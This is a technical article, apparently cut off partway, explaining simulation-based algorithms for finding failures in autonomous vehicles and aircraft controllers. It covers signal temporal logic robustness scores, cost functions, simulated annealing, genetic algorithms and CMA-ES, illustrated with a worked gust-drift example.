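# Algorithms for finding failures in simulated autonomous systems: optimisation, path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling

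## What it means to search for failures in simulation

Safety validation checks that an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer, behaves safely in its intended environment. One branch runs the system in a simulator and searches for conditions that make it fail, such as a series of gusts, a pedestrian who steps out late, or a burst of sensor noise. The search usually treats the system as a black box, meaning that an algorithm can run the system and observe its behaviour but doesn't use any knowledge of how it works inside.

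Much of the vocabulary, and the division of the algorithms into four families, comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), by Corso, Moss and colleagues at Stanford University and NASA. A cyber-physical system combines software and physical parts that interact over time, as in a robot, a car or a planetary rover. Three of the survey's five authors have since written a textbook with Sydney Katz, *Algorithms for Validation*, which MIT Press has announced in hardback for about 10 November 2026. A free PDF has been available since at least July 2025, when the JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, which works through some of the book's methods, directed its audience to it.

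### Why road miles and proofs leave a gap

Test driving is a slow way to show that a car is safe, because fatal accidents are rare. In the United States about one death occurs for every 100 million miles of driving, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Suppose a driverless car has a death rate of $r$ per mile. Its chance of covering $N$ miles without a death is about $e^{-rN}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $r$, a tester must drive without a death until that chance falls to 5%, which happens at $N = \ln(20)/r$, or roughly $3/r$. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rate in the RAND calculation as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

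In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock found that demonstrating an autonomous vehicle's safety by test-driving would in some cases take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Ten years later, one company has come close to the 275 million miles, though not to the hundreds of billions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a French news report from September 2026, gives 271.3 million up to the end of June. These miles provide real evidence about the more common kinds of crash. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance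 in the same areas. But it still does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

More miles will fix that in time, but they will not help with the decision to release. The 220.6 million miles were driven on public streets after deployment, and they pool many versions of the hardware and software. A new version starts with no miles of its own. Waymo therefore uses its road statistics as a check after release, and judges each new version beforehand by separate methods. Test tracks fill only part of this gap. They are slow and expensive, and RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* points out that they limit what testers can control and observe.

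Formal verification, at the opposite extreme from road testing, tries to prove that no failure is possible. It is a white-box method, which means it needs a mathematical description of how the system works internally. A verification tool uses this description to check every possible execution, and either finds a failure or proves that there is none. No amount of testing can provide that guarantee. However, the number of executions grows very rapidly with the size of the system. Engineers have verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters to be generally too large for such techniques. Modern vehicles use large networks to perceive the road and make decisions.

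Size is one difficulty, and modelling the environment is another. "The car shall not hit a pedestrian" concerns both the car and the pedestrian, so a proof also needs a mathematical model of pedestrians, and it holds only as far as that model is right. Simulation has the same weakness, because a search can find only failures that the simulator can produce, and it may find some that could not happen in the real world.

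Simulated runs are cheap and harmless, and the tester decides what happens in them. The simplest use is to replay known accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver or the other with its own software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Such replays test an autonomous system against mistakes that people make. Testers have to search for mistakes that only the system would make, because replays are unlikely to expose them.

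The black-box assumption widens the range of systems that a search can handle. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so the term covers a large neural network whose weights are all known as well as a product whose maker keeps the code secret. In a plain-language companion to the survey on the Stanford AI Lab blog, the group expects these algorithms to serve both the engineers who build a system and outside bodies that assess it for a regulator. However, a black-box search cannot guarantee that a system is safe. Anyone can use the simulator to replay a failure that the search finds, but if it finds none, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor, and telling which requires careful statistical arguments.

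### The parts of the problem and the three tasks

In the JuliaCon talk's example, two aircraft are on a collision course, and a controller tries to steer one of them clear using observations that contain errors. The controller is the *system under test*. The *environment* includes everything in the simulation that acts on the controller, such as the other aircraft, the air and the sensors. A *disturbance* is an input that the search may choose at one time step. Here it is an observation error, but it need not be noise; in a driving simulation, it could be the acceleration of another car.

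One simulated run of $T$ steps has a *disturbance sequence* $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$. The simulator turns it into a sequence of states $\mathbf{s}$, such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft at every step:

$$\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x}).$$

The function $f$ covers both the system under test and the environment. Corso and colleagues hold both fixed, so only the disturbances can change the outcome. Many simulators don't meet this condition because they draw random numbers of their own, so the same $\mathbf{x}$ can fail on one run and pass on the next. The tester then has to include those random numbers in $\mathbf{x}$, fix their values, or use a method that tolerates the noise.

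The *requirement*, written $\psi$, separates acceptable runs from failures. A standard requirement for aircraft is that two of them must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally while less than 100 feet apart vertically. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language that also provides a way to score a run. The methods here deal with safety requirements, which forbid a bad event, so a single run in which the event happens is enough to show that the system violates the requirement. No finite run can show a violation of a requirement that something good will happen eventually, with no deadline.

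Last comes the *disturbance model* $p(\mathbf{x})$, a probability distribution that describes how likely each sequence is in the real environment. Engineers build it from data or from expert judgement. With these parts in hand, the survey distinguishes three tasks. *Falsification* asks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

A sequence that meets this condition is a *counterexample*. Falsification makes no use of $p$, which is convenient when nobody has a disturbance model and awkward when the counterexample turns out to be something like a hurricane that lasts one second. *Most-likely failure analysis* brings the model in and asks for the counterexample with the highest probability density:

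$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often a run drawn from the disturbance model would fail:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not.

An engineer looking for bugs may be content with falsification, since any reproducible failure is something to debug. An authority that has to accept or reject an aircraft wants the probability of failure. The most likely failure is more informative than an arbitrary one, but less informative than the probability, because it is a single sequence and does not show how many other sequences also end in failure. A system with a thousand moderately unlikely failure modes can be more dangerous than a system with a single, likelier one.

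### A worked example with known answers

In most real problems nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to judge what an algorithm has achieved. The *drift example* is a toy problem with a known answer. A vehicle starts at position 0 and does not correct its course. At each of sixteen time steps, a gust pushes it sideways by $x_t$, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The final position is the sum of the gusts, and the run is a failure if that position is 16 or more.

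The failure probability follows at once. A sum of sixteen independent standard normal variables is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so the threshold lies four standard deviations out:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1 - \Phi(4) \approx 3.17 \times 10^{-5},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. That is about 3.17 failures in 100,000 runs, or one in 31,600.

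For the most-likely failure, the density of a sequence is

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = (2\pi)^{-8} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{16} x_t^2\Big),$$

so the task is to make the sum of squares as small as possible while the plain sum stays at 16 or above. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $\sum x_t^2 \ge (\sum x_t)^2/16$, and the right-hand side is at least 16. Equality holds only when all the gusts are equal and add up to exactly 16. The most-likely failure is therefore a gust of 1 at every step: a mild, steady wind from one side.

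A single gust of 16 with fifteen steps of calm is also a counterexample, and a falsification algorithm would be right to return it, but its density is lower than the steady wind's by a factor of $e^{120}$, or about $10^{52}$. The steady wind is the most likely failure, but it is a smoothed version of what an observer would typically see. In runs that fail, the gusts average slightly more than 1 and scatter around that average almost as widely as in any ordinary run.

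The three tasks also differ in how much they depend on the disturbance model. Suppose the engineers assumed that gusts have a standard deviation of 1, but the real figure is 1.1. The most likely failure stays the same, since it is still the sequence with the smallest sum of squares. But the failure probability rises to about 1.4 in 10,000, more than four times the engineers' estimate, although the real standard deviation is only 10% higher than they assumed. Estimates of small probabilities are often this sensitive to errors in the model because they depend on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest.

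### What brute force costs

The most direct way to estimate the failure probability is *plain Monte Carlo*: draw $N$ sequences from the disturbance model, simulate each one, and report the fraction that fail. The estimate is correct on average, whatever the system is like. Its standard error relative to the true value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - P_{\text{fail}}}{N \, P_{\text{fail}}}}.$$

Reducing this error to 10% in the drift example takes about 3.2 million runs, of which around a hundred will fail. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. After 10,000 runs, there is still a 73% chance of having seen no failure. The smaller the failure probability, the more runs it takes to estimate it precisely, a problem called the "curse of rarity" in the 2025 lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*.

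How long 3.2 million runs take depends on the simulator. In the drift example, they take a few seconds on a laptop. If each run took a minute, as a detailed driving simulation easily might, one computer would need six years and a thousand computers a little over two days, which a large company could afford. But a failure probability of one in 100 million would require ten billion runs, which would take the thousand computers nineteen years. Systems near the end of their development tend to have failure probabilities closer to this second figure, because their engineers have already removed the failures that were easy to find.

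An advantage of plain Monte Carlo is that its error depends only on the failure probability and the number of runs, not on the length of a run or the number of disturbances in it. An example with 16,000 gusts and the same failure probability would need the same 3.2 million runs, although each would take longer.

Systematic search, by contrast, tries every possible sequence of gusts. If each gust can take one of five values (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2), a run of 16 gusts has $5^{16}$ possible sequences, about 153 billion. Trying them all at a thousand simulations a second would take almost five years, and each extra gust multiplies the work by five. This exponential growth with the length of a run distinguishes the problem from a search for one bad setting. Both the survey and the Stanford AI Lab post list scalability among the field's main unsolved difficulties.

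The same grid shows how much the three tasks can differ in difficulty. Of the 153 billion sequences, about 401 million, or one in 380, end at 16 or beyond. A search that draws every gust value with equal probability, instead of at its natural frequency, should find a counterexample within a few hundred tries, so falsifying the drift example is easy. But only one of those 401 million counterexamples is the most likely failure, the steady wind of strength 1. The one in 380 is also not the failure probability, because the count gives a gust of 2 the same weight as a calm. Finding failures quickly does not show that they are likely, or that the most likely one has been found.

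### Four ways to do better

An algorithm has to exploit something about the problem to beat brute force. Corso and colleagues sort the algorithms into four families by the information they use, what they require of the simulator and the task they suit.

- Optimisation exploits the score of a whole run: it tries complete disturbance sequences, sees how close each came to failure, and uses the scores to choose the next sequences.
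- Path planning exploits the states visited along the way: it grows a tree of partial runs from the starting state and extends it towards failure or into states that the search has not yet reached.
- Reinforcement learning exploits a learned policy: it trains an adversary that looks at the current state and picks the next disturbance, with a reward for bringing about failures.
- Importance sampling exploits the probabilities: it draws runs from a distribution under which failures are common, and weights each result to correct for the change.

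The survey assigns optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning to falsification and most-likely failure analysis, and importance sampling to the estimation of failure probability, but these groups overlap. The most common importance sampling methods work on whole disturbance sequences and don't use the states in between, so according to the survey they share the strengths and weaknesses of optimisation. An importance sampler also needs failures to learn from, and in principle any of the other families can supply them.

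Most methods in all four families also need more information than whether a run passed or failed, such as the final position in the drift example. There, 99.997% of ordinary runs pass, and without the final position a run that ended at 15.9 looks the same as one that ended at −3.

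## Scoring how close a run came to failure

Pass-or-fail results give a search no guidance until it finds its first failure. A *cost function* gives each run a number that is lower the closer the run came to failure. In the drift example, a natural choice is 16 minus the final position. A run that ends at −3 then has a cost of 19 and one that ends at 15.9 has a cost of 0.1, so the search can keep the second run and try small changes to it.

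Corso and colleagues require only that the cost be below a fixed threshold exactly when the run is a failure. The tester chooses the rest of the cost function, and a poor choice can make the search look for failures where there are none.

### From miss distance to a formal requirement

The usual measure for collisions is the *miss distance*, the smallest distance between two vehicles during the run. It is easy to compute and needs no formal language, but it only suits requirements about a single distance. The aircraft rule from the previous section involves two, because it forbids aircraft from being closer than 500 feet horizontally and closer than 100 feet vertically at the same time. Two aircraft 450 feet apart at the same height break this rule, but they comply if one is 450 feet directly above the other, even though the straight-line distance is the same.

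*Signal temporal logic* (STL) can express such rules exactly. Its smallest formulas are statements about one instant, such as "the horizontal distance is below 500 feet". The words "not", "and" and "or" combine them, and three operators add time. *Always* requires a formula to hold throughout an interval, and *eventually* requires it to hold at least once in the interval. *Until* requires one formula to hold up to the moment another becomes true, as in "the car stays still until the pedestrian has left the crossing".

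Each formula also has a *robustness*, written $\rho$, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies it. The definition is recursive: the robustness of a long formula comes from the robustness of its parts. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set it out along these lines:

| Formula | Meaning at time $t$ | Robustness at time $t$ |
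|---|---|---|
| $\mu \ge 0$ | the quantity $\mu$ is at least 0 | $\mu(s_t)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ does not hold | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ | both hold | $\min(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t))$ |
| $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ | at least one holds | $\max(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t))$ |
| $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds at every instant from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | minimum of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ over those instants |
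| $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds at one or more of those instants | maximum of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ over those instants |
| $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ (until) | $\varphi_2$ holds at one of those instants, $t'$, and $\varphi_1$ holds from $t$ to $t'$ | $\max_{t'} \min\big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\, \min_{t \le t'' \le t'} \rho(\varphi_1,t'')\big)$ |

A run with a positive score satisfies the requirement, and a run with a negative score violates it. A run that scores exactly zero may do either.

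The aircraft rule in STL is $\Box\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$, where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. The two inner statements have robustness $500 - d_h$ and $100 - d_v$. "And" takes the smaller of these, "not" flips the sign, and "always" takes the minimum over time, which gives

$$\rho = \min_t \; \max(d_h - 500,\; d_v - 100).$$

In an example run with three instants, $(d_h, d_v)$ is (620, 150), (480, 130) and (300, 160). The larger of the two margins at each instant is 120, 30 and 60, so the robustness is the smallest of these, 30. At (480, 130) the aircraft were too close horizontally and met the rule only because they had 30 feet of vertical separation to spare. Judged by miss distance, the closest instant would have been (300, 160), where the aircraft were only 340 feet apart in a straight line but had more vertical separation to spare. A robustness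 of 30 also means that the run would still have passed if every distance in it had been off by less than 30 feet.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6 by the deadline, for a robustness of +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. Full throttle at all seven points gives a robustness of −0.21, which makes it a counterexample. A car that never moved would score 120, but a pass-or-fail test would give it the same result as the near miss.

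### How robustness can mislead a search

Robustness remains the standard guide. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition between falsification tools, describes such measures as typical of the field. One entrant, however, combines them with scores that its engineers write by hand. The known faults of robustness all come from the minima and maxima in the table.

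#### Differences of scale

When a requirement combines quantities of different sizes, the score can depend on only one of them. The score is the larger margin when the conditions are joined by "or", and the smaller margin when they are joined by "and". Suppose two aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. If they are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically, their margins are 2,500 and 300, so the score is 2,500, and a disturbance that only brings them closer in height leaves it unchanged. Changing the units of one quantity can change which margin sets the score, and so redirect the search, even though the system is the same.

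Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, measured how much differences in scale harm the search. One requirement was that a car's speed stay below 135 and its engine speed below 4,780 revolutions per minute. They multiplied the car's speed and its limit by various factors, then ran Breach, an established falsification tool, thirty times on each version. They also ran their own method, which used the same optimiser but scored the runs differently.

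| Speed multiplied by | Successes of Breach (out of 30) | Successes of the bandit method (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 29 |

Normalisation, which divides each quantity by its range so that all margins are of similar size, is the obvious remedy but has two problems. The tester may not know the ranges in advance, as Corso and colleagues point out, and, more seriously, normalisation can make the search less successful. Multiplying the speed by 10, which is roughly what normalisation would do here, cut Breach's average from 14.1 successes to 0.4 across all the speed limits that Zhang and colleagues tried for this requirement. With the scales matched, Breach used its runs to look for ways to push the engine past 4,780, which this car cannot do. Matching the scales takes no account of which half of the requirement can fail. The small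 units had helped because they made the speed margin the smaller one, which directed the search to the half that could fail.

Their own method keeps the margins separate and finds out by trial which one to work on. It treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. In each round the algorithm picks one half of the requirement and takes an optimisation step against that half alone. The reward is the fraction of the margin removed so far, so a speed margin that has shrunk from 40 to 10 gives a reward of 0.75, whatever the unit. The algorithm favours the half with the better record, but adds a bonus for a half that it has rarely tried. The method also beat Breach in both success rate and time on the benchmarks with their original units.

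A requirement with an "or" needs more care, because it fails only when both halves fail at the same instant. The algorithm therefore scores one half only at the instants when the other fails. For the aircraft, it would reduce the vertical distance at moments when the horizontal distance is below 500 feet. This works if such moments are easy to produce. The published version handles only two sub-requirements at a time.

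#### Kinks and flat stretches

Suppose a disturbance adds height at (480, 130) in the three-instant run. The score rises by one foot for each foot added until it reaches 60, then stops rising because (300, 160) has become the minimum. The score therefore has a kink where the minimum moves from one instant to another. Small changes at instants other than the minimum do not affect the score, so most of the gradients that a gradient-based method would follow are zero.

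Leung and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. One version is

$$\widetilde{\min}(a_1,\dots,a_m) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\beta a_i},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a closer fit and sharper corners. For the margins 120, 30 and 60, $\beta = 0.1$ gives 29.5, close to the true 30. But $\beta = 0.01$ gives −46, a negative score for a run that passed. This formula always errs on the low side, by at most $\log(m)/\beta$ according to *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020). Leung and colleagues also offer a weighted average in which the smallest margins count most. It errs on the high side, with 57 at $\beta = 0.01$, so it can give a positive score to a run that failed.

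Which error is tolerable depends on how the score is used. The 2020 work on symbolic control uses approximations that never exceed the true value, so a positive score guarantees a satisfactory run, which suits controller design. A search for failures needs reliable negative scores, which it can get with little extra computation by recomputing the exact robustness of any run before reporting it. *STLCG++* (2025), a more recent toolkit, describes a common practice in deep learning of starting with a loose approximation and tightening it as the optimisation proceeds.

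Smoothing the score helps black-box searches less than one might expect from the amount of work on it. A smooth score can be differentiated with respect to the states of the run, but differentiating it with respect to the disturbances also requires differentiating the simulator, which a black-box search cannot do.

#### One instant decides the score

Since "always" takes a minimum over time, a run with a single brief close approach scores the same as a run that stays near the limit throughout. Leung and colleagues note that this makes the score sensitive to noise at one point. They instead use a weighted sum of the margins over an interval, so that every instant contributes. However, the sign of the score then no longer reliably shows whether the run failed. If the margin of 30 in the example became −30, the run would be a failure, but the plain average of the three margins would still be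 +50.

An exponential transform is a compromise between the minimum and the average. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each time step by

$$e^{-\rho_t} - 1,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the margin at that step, and add up the results. They derive this from a smooth approximation of the minimum over time. A step with a comfortable margin contributes almost −1, a step on the boundary contributes 0, and a violation contributes a positive amount that grows exponentially with its depth. Every step counts, but the dangerous ones count most. Here a higher total is worse for the system under test, so the search maximises it.

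The transform brings back the problem of scale, because it is useful only when margins are of the order of 1. With the aircraft margins in feet, $e^{-30}$ and $e^{-60}$ are both effectively zero, so margins of 30 and 60 feet would be indistinguishable in the search. In units of 100 feet, the contributions are −0.70, −0.26 and −0.45, which separate the instants well. As with the average, a failing run can have a negative total, so Akazaki and colleagues check the original requirement at the end of each run.

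Ordinary STL cannot express some requirements that concern the whole run. In *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add an operator for the total time during which a property holds and define a robustness measure for it. This makes it possible to score a rule such as "the aircraft may be within 1,000 feet of each other for no more than ten seconds in all". They use the operator to monitor a microgrid and an artificial pancreas.

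Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues (2026) keep the standard score but add information about each run. They use a large language model to run the search, and give it each past run's robustness, the *critical time* (the moment that determined the score), and the system's outputs at that moment. In the speed example, the model would receive the critical time of 20 seconds and the speed at that moment. A conventional optimiser cannot use this extra information because it accepts only one number per run. They report that adding it improved the search.

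### Adding likelihood to the cost

All these scores measure closeness to failure and take no account of how probable a run is. When the goal is the most-likely failure, the disturbance model $p$ has to enter the cost, and Corso and colleagues give two ways to do it. One is a switch:

$$c'(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if the run passes} \\ -p(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if the run fails.} \end{cases}$$

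The search first looks for any failure, then for more probable ones. With a failure threshold of zero, every failure has a lower cost than every passing run, so the most likely failure has the lowest possible cost. In the drift example, that failure is the steady wind of strength 1.

However, likelihood doesn't affect the search until it finds a failure, so the first one it finds may be very improbable, such as the single gust of 16, and far from the most likely failure. The densities are also tiny, about $10^{-10}$ for the steady wind and $10^{-62}$ for the single gust, so an optimiser with ordinary tolerances would treat both as zero. Comparing failures by $\log p$ solves this, provided that the search still ranks every failure ahead of every passing run.

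The alternative is a penalty on improbable disturbances, which applies from the start:

$$c'(\mathbf{x}) = c(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda\, p(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

Corso and colleagues suggest that this may be easier to optimise, since likelihood guides the search before it has found any failure. The tester has to choose $\lambda$, though, and the drift example shows how much depends on it. With $\log p$ in place of $p$, again because the densities are so small, the cost is

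$$16 - \sum_{t=1}^{16} x_t + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{16} x_t^2$$

plus a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to each gust to zero gives $x_t = 1/\lambda$, and hence a final position of $16/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the minimum is exactly the steady wind. At $\lambda = 2$ it is a run of gusts of 0.5 that ends at position 8, which is no failure at all. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the gusts are 2 and the vehicle ends at 32, a real failure but about 26 billion times less dense than the most likely one. In a real problem nobody knows the right value beforehand, so the tester has to try several.

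Penalties can also encode knowledge that no probability model contains. Corso and colleagues cite a driving study that adds a penalty when the simulated traffic breaks the rules of the road.

### Scoring a run that has not finished

A method that builds a run step by step has to score it before it ends. Robustness is a property of the whole run, so an unfinished run has only a range of possible values. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) defines an interval that contains the robustness of every possible continuation, and gives an algorithm to update this interval as the run proceeds.

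After the distances (620, 150) and (480, 130), the interval for the aircraft is [−100, 30]. The upper end is 30 because an "always" requirement takes the minimum over the run, which later instants can lower but never raise. The lower end is −100 because that is the score for a collision, the worst continuation, where both distances are zero. If the upper end falls below zero, failure is certain and the simulation can stop. If the lower end rises above zero, failure is impossible and the search can abandon the branch. An "eventually" requirement takes the maximum instead, so the lower end rises as the run improves.

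The method can also be used with scores other than the standard one. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) constructs similar intervals for a related logic, including one for a robustness score based on arithmetic and geometric means.

These bounds are correct but often uninformative. After the instant (300, 160), the aircraft interval is still [−100, 30], although the aircraft have come much closer horizontally. In a speed example from *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), the upper bound has dropped to 0 by time 20, and no continuation can raise it. A sequential search that relies on the upper bound gets no new information from later steps unless they are worse than the worst so far. Some reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem by rewarding individual steps according to the probability of each disturbance or its part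 in causing a violation.

In the drift example, the interval doesn't help until the last gust, because the requirement concerns only the final position and a gust can be of any size. If no gust could exceed 2 in either direction, a vehicle at −1 after eight steps could reach 15 at most, and the search could drop that run. But calculating this bound requires information about how gusts move the vehicle, which a black-box search lacks.

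## Optimisation over whole disturbance sequences

An optimiser needs only one value from each run, the cost $c(\mathbf{x})$ of its disturbance sequence $\mathbf{x}$. It stops when a cost falls below the failure threshold or the simulation budget runs out.

This approach is attractive to testers because the simulator only has to accept a list of inputs and return a score. It does not have to report where the vehicles were during the run, stop halfway, or restart from a saved state. A supplier that wants to keep its software secret can run the simulator on its own computers and share only the scores. Corso and colleagues consider optimisation a good choice whenever the simulation's state is unavailable, for technical or privacy reasons.

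The optimisers also exist already, and falsification tools use several general-purpose ones unchanged. A tester mainly needs them to escape *local minima*, which are sequences that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Suppose an intruding aircraft passes 700 feet from a controlled one, just far enough away to set off no alert. If the intruder turns in slightly, the controller reacts and the distance grows to 900 feet. A collision may need a much later and sharper turn, and a search that accepts only improvements would never find that turn.

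### Simulated annealing

*Simulated annealing* gets out of such traps by accepting some changes for the worse. It makes a random change to the current sequence $\mathbf{x}$ and simulates the result, $\mathbf{x}'$. If $\mathbf{x}'$ is a counterexample, the search returns it. If not, $\mathbf{x}'$ replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with probability

$$\min\big(1,\; e^{-\beta\,(c(\mathbf{x}') - c(\mathbf{x}))}\big).$$

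A run with a lower cost always replaces the current one. A run with a higher cost replaces it with a probability that depends on $\beta$, which acts as an inverse temperature. The algorithm starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it gradually, which corresponds to slow cooling. In the drift example, a change that moves the final position from 10 back to 9 raises the cost by 1. The search accepts this change 90% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, 37% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and less than 1% of the time at $\beta = 5$. It therefore explores widely at first and accepts almost only improvements by the end.

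The usual random change adds normally distributed noise to every disturbance, which can push a disturbance past its limit, such as a brake pedal past the floor. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy by Abbas and colleagues called *hit-and-run*. The algorithm picks a random direction in the space of sequences, calculates how far it can move in that direction before some disturbance reaches its limit, and draws a random point from that range.

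One disturbance near its limit can restrict how far all the others move. Suppose each gust in the drift example must lie between −2 and 2, and one gust is already at 1.9. A hit-and-run move that raises all sixteen gusts equally can raise them by 0.1 at most. Aerts and colleagues avoided this by choosing the step length separately for each disturbance, which would leave the other fifteen gusts free to move further.

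Aerts and colleagues also noticed that a fixed time step may rule out failures that depend on how fast the input changes. Their method, *input-signal-space optimisation*, nests two searches. The outer search uses annealing to choose the number of steps in the sequence, and the inner search looks for the lowest-cost sequence with that many steps. This found failures more effectively on some problems, but each change in the number of steps requires a new inner search.

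Annealing is still in use as the optimiser in ATheNA, the 2026 ARCH-COMP entrant with the hand-written scores. For the rule that a car must stay below a speed of 120, the score rewards high throttle and light braking. According to Khandait and colleagues, ATheNA's team wrote these scores by reverse-engineering each model, and for two rules about gear changes they gave the ordinary robustness no weight. On those two rules, the annealing only tuned a failure the engineers already had in mind.

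### Evolving a population of runs

A *genetic algorithm* keeps many sequences at once. It picks parents at random, favouring those with low cost, and combines pairs of them into new sequences (*crossover*). It then makes small random changes (*mutation*), simulates the results and repeats. Corso and colleagues describe two kinds of crossover from a 2003 study of embedded controllers, one that joins pieces of the two parents end to end and one that averages them.

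Joining pieces of two runs can achieve in one step what would take annealing many steps. Suppose that in one run of the drift example the first eight gusts add up to 10 and the last eight to −1, while in another run they add up to −2 and 9. The runs end at 9 and 7, so both pass. A child with the first half of the first run and the second half of the second ends at 19 and fails. This works because the vehicle doesn't react to the gusts. If a controller had corrected for the first eight gusts, the last eight might no longer do any harm. Genetic algorithms aren't guaranteed to converge, but testers have used them successfully on problems with very large input spaces, such as collision avoidance among several aircraft.

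The *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy*, or CMA-ES, replaces crossover with statistics. It draws each generation of sequences from a normal distribution with mean $\mathbf{m}$ and covariance $\sigma^2 C$, simulates them, and ranks them by cost. The new mean is a weighted average of the best sequences $\mathbf{x}_{(1)}, \dots, \mathbf{x}_{(\mu)}$, with the most weight on the best:

$$\mathbf{m}' = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,\mathbf{x}_{(i)}.$$

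The algorithm then reshapes the distribution. In a simplified form, the update is

$$C' = (1-\eta)\,C + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,\frac{(\mathbf{x}_{(i)} - \mathbf{m})(\mathbf{x}_{(i)} - \mathbf{m})^{\top}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This stretches the distribution along directions in which good sequences lay and shrinks it along the rest. A separate rule adjusts the overall step size $\sigma$, raising it when successive moves of the mean point the same way and lowering it when they cancel out. In the drift example, the best sequences of the first generation are those with the most wind from one side, so the mean moves towards a steady wind and the distribution lengthens in that direction.

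CMA-ES uses only the order of the costs, so multiplying them all by a thousand or taking their logarithms doesn't affect the search. This helps when looking for the most likely failure, where the cost includes tiny probability densities. It doesn't help when one part of a requirement masks another because its values are much larger, since the order itself is then misleading. ForeSee, a competition tool built to deal with this problem of scale, offers CMA-ES as its only optimiser because its developers found it did better than the alternatives.

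*Extended ant-colony optimisation* also learns from many runs. It divides the disturbance range at each time step into equal cells and assigns each cell an amount of "pheromone". A simulated ant builds a sequence by choosing one cell per step, favouring cells with more pheromone, and then picking a random value inside that cell. Runs with a low cost add pheromone to the cells they used. With five cells per gust, the drift example needs only 80 pheromone values to guide a search over 153 billion combinations of cells.

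### Bayesian optimisation

All these methods rely on simulations being fast enough to run hundreds or thousands of times. When one run takes minutes or hours, it is worth choosing each run more carefully. *Bayesian optimisation* does this with a *surrogate model*, a statistical approximation of the cost function that is quick to evaluate.

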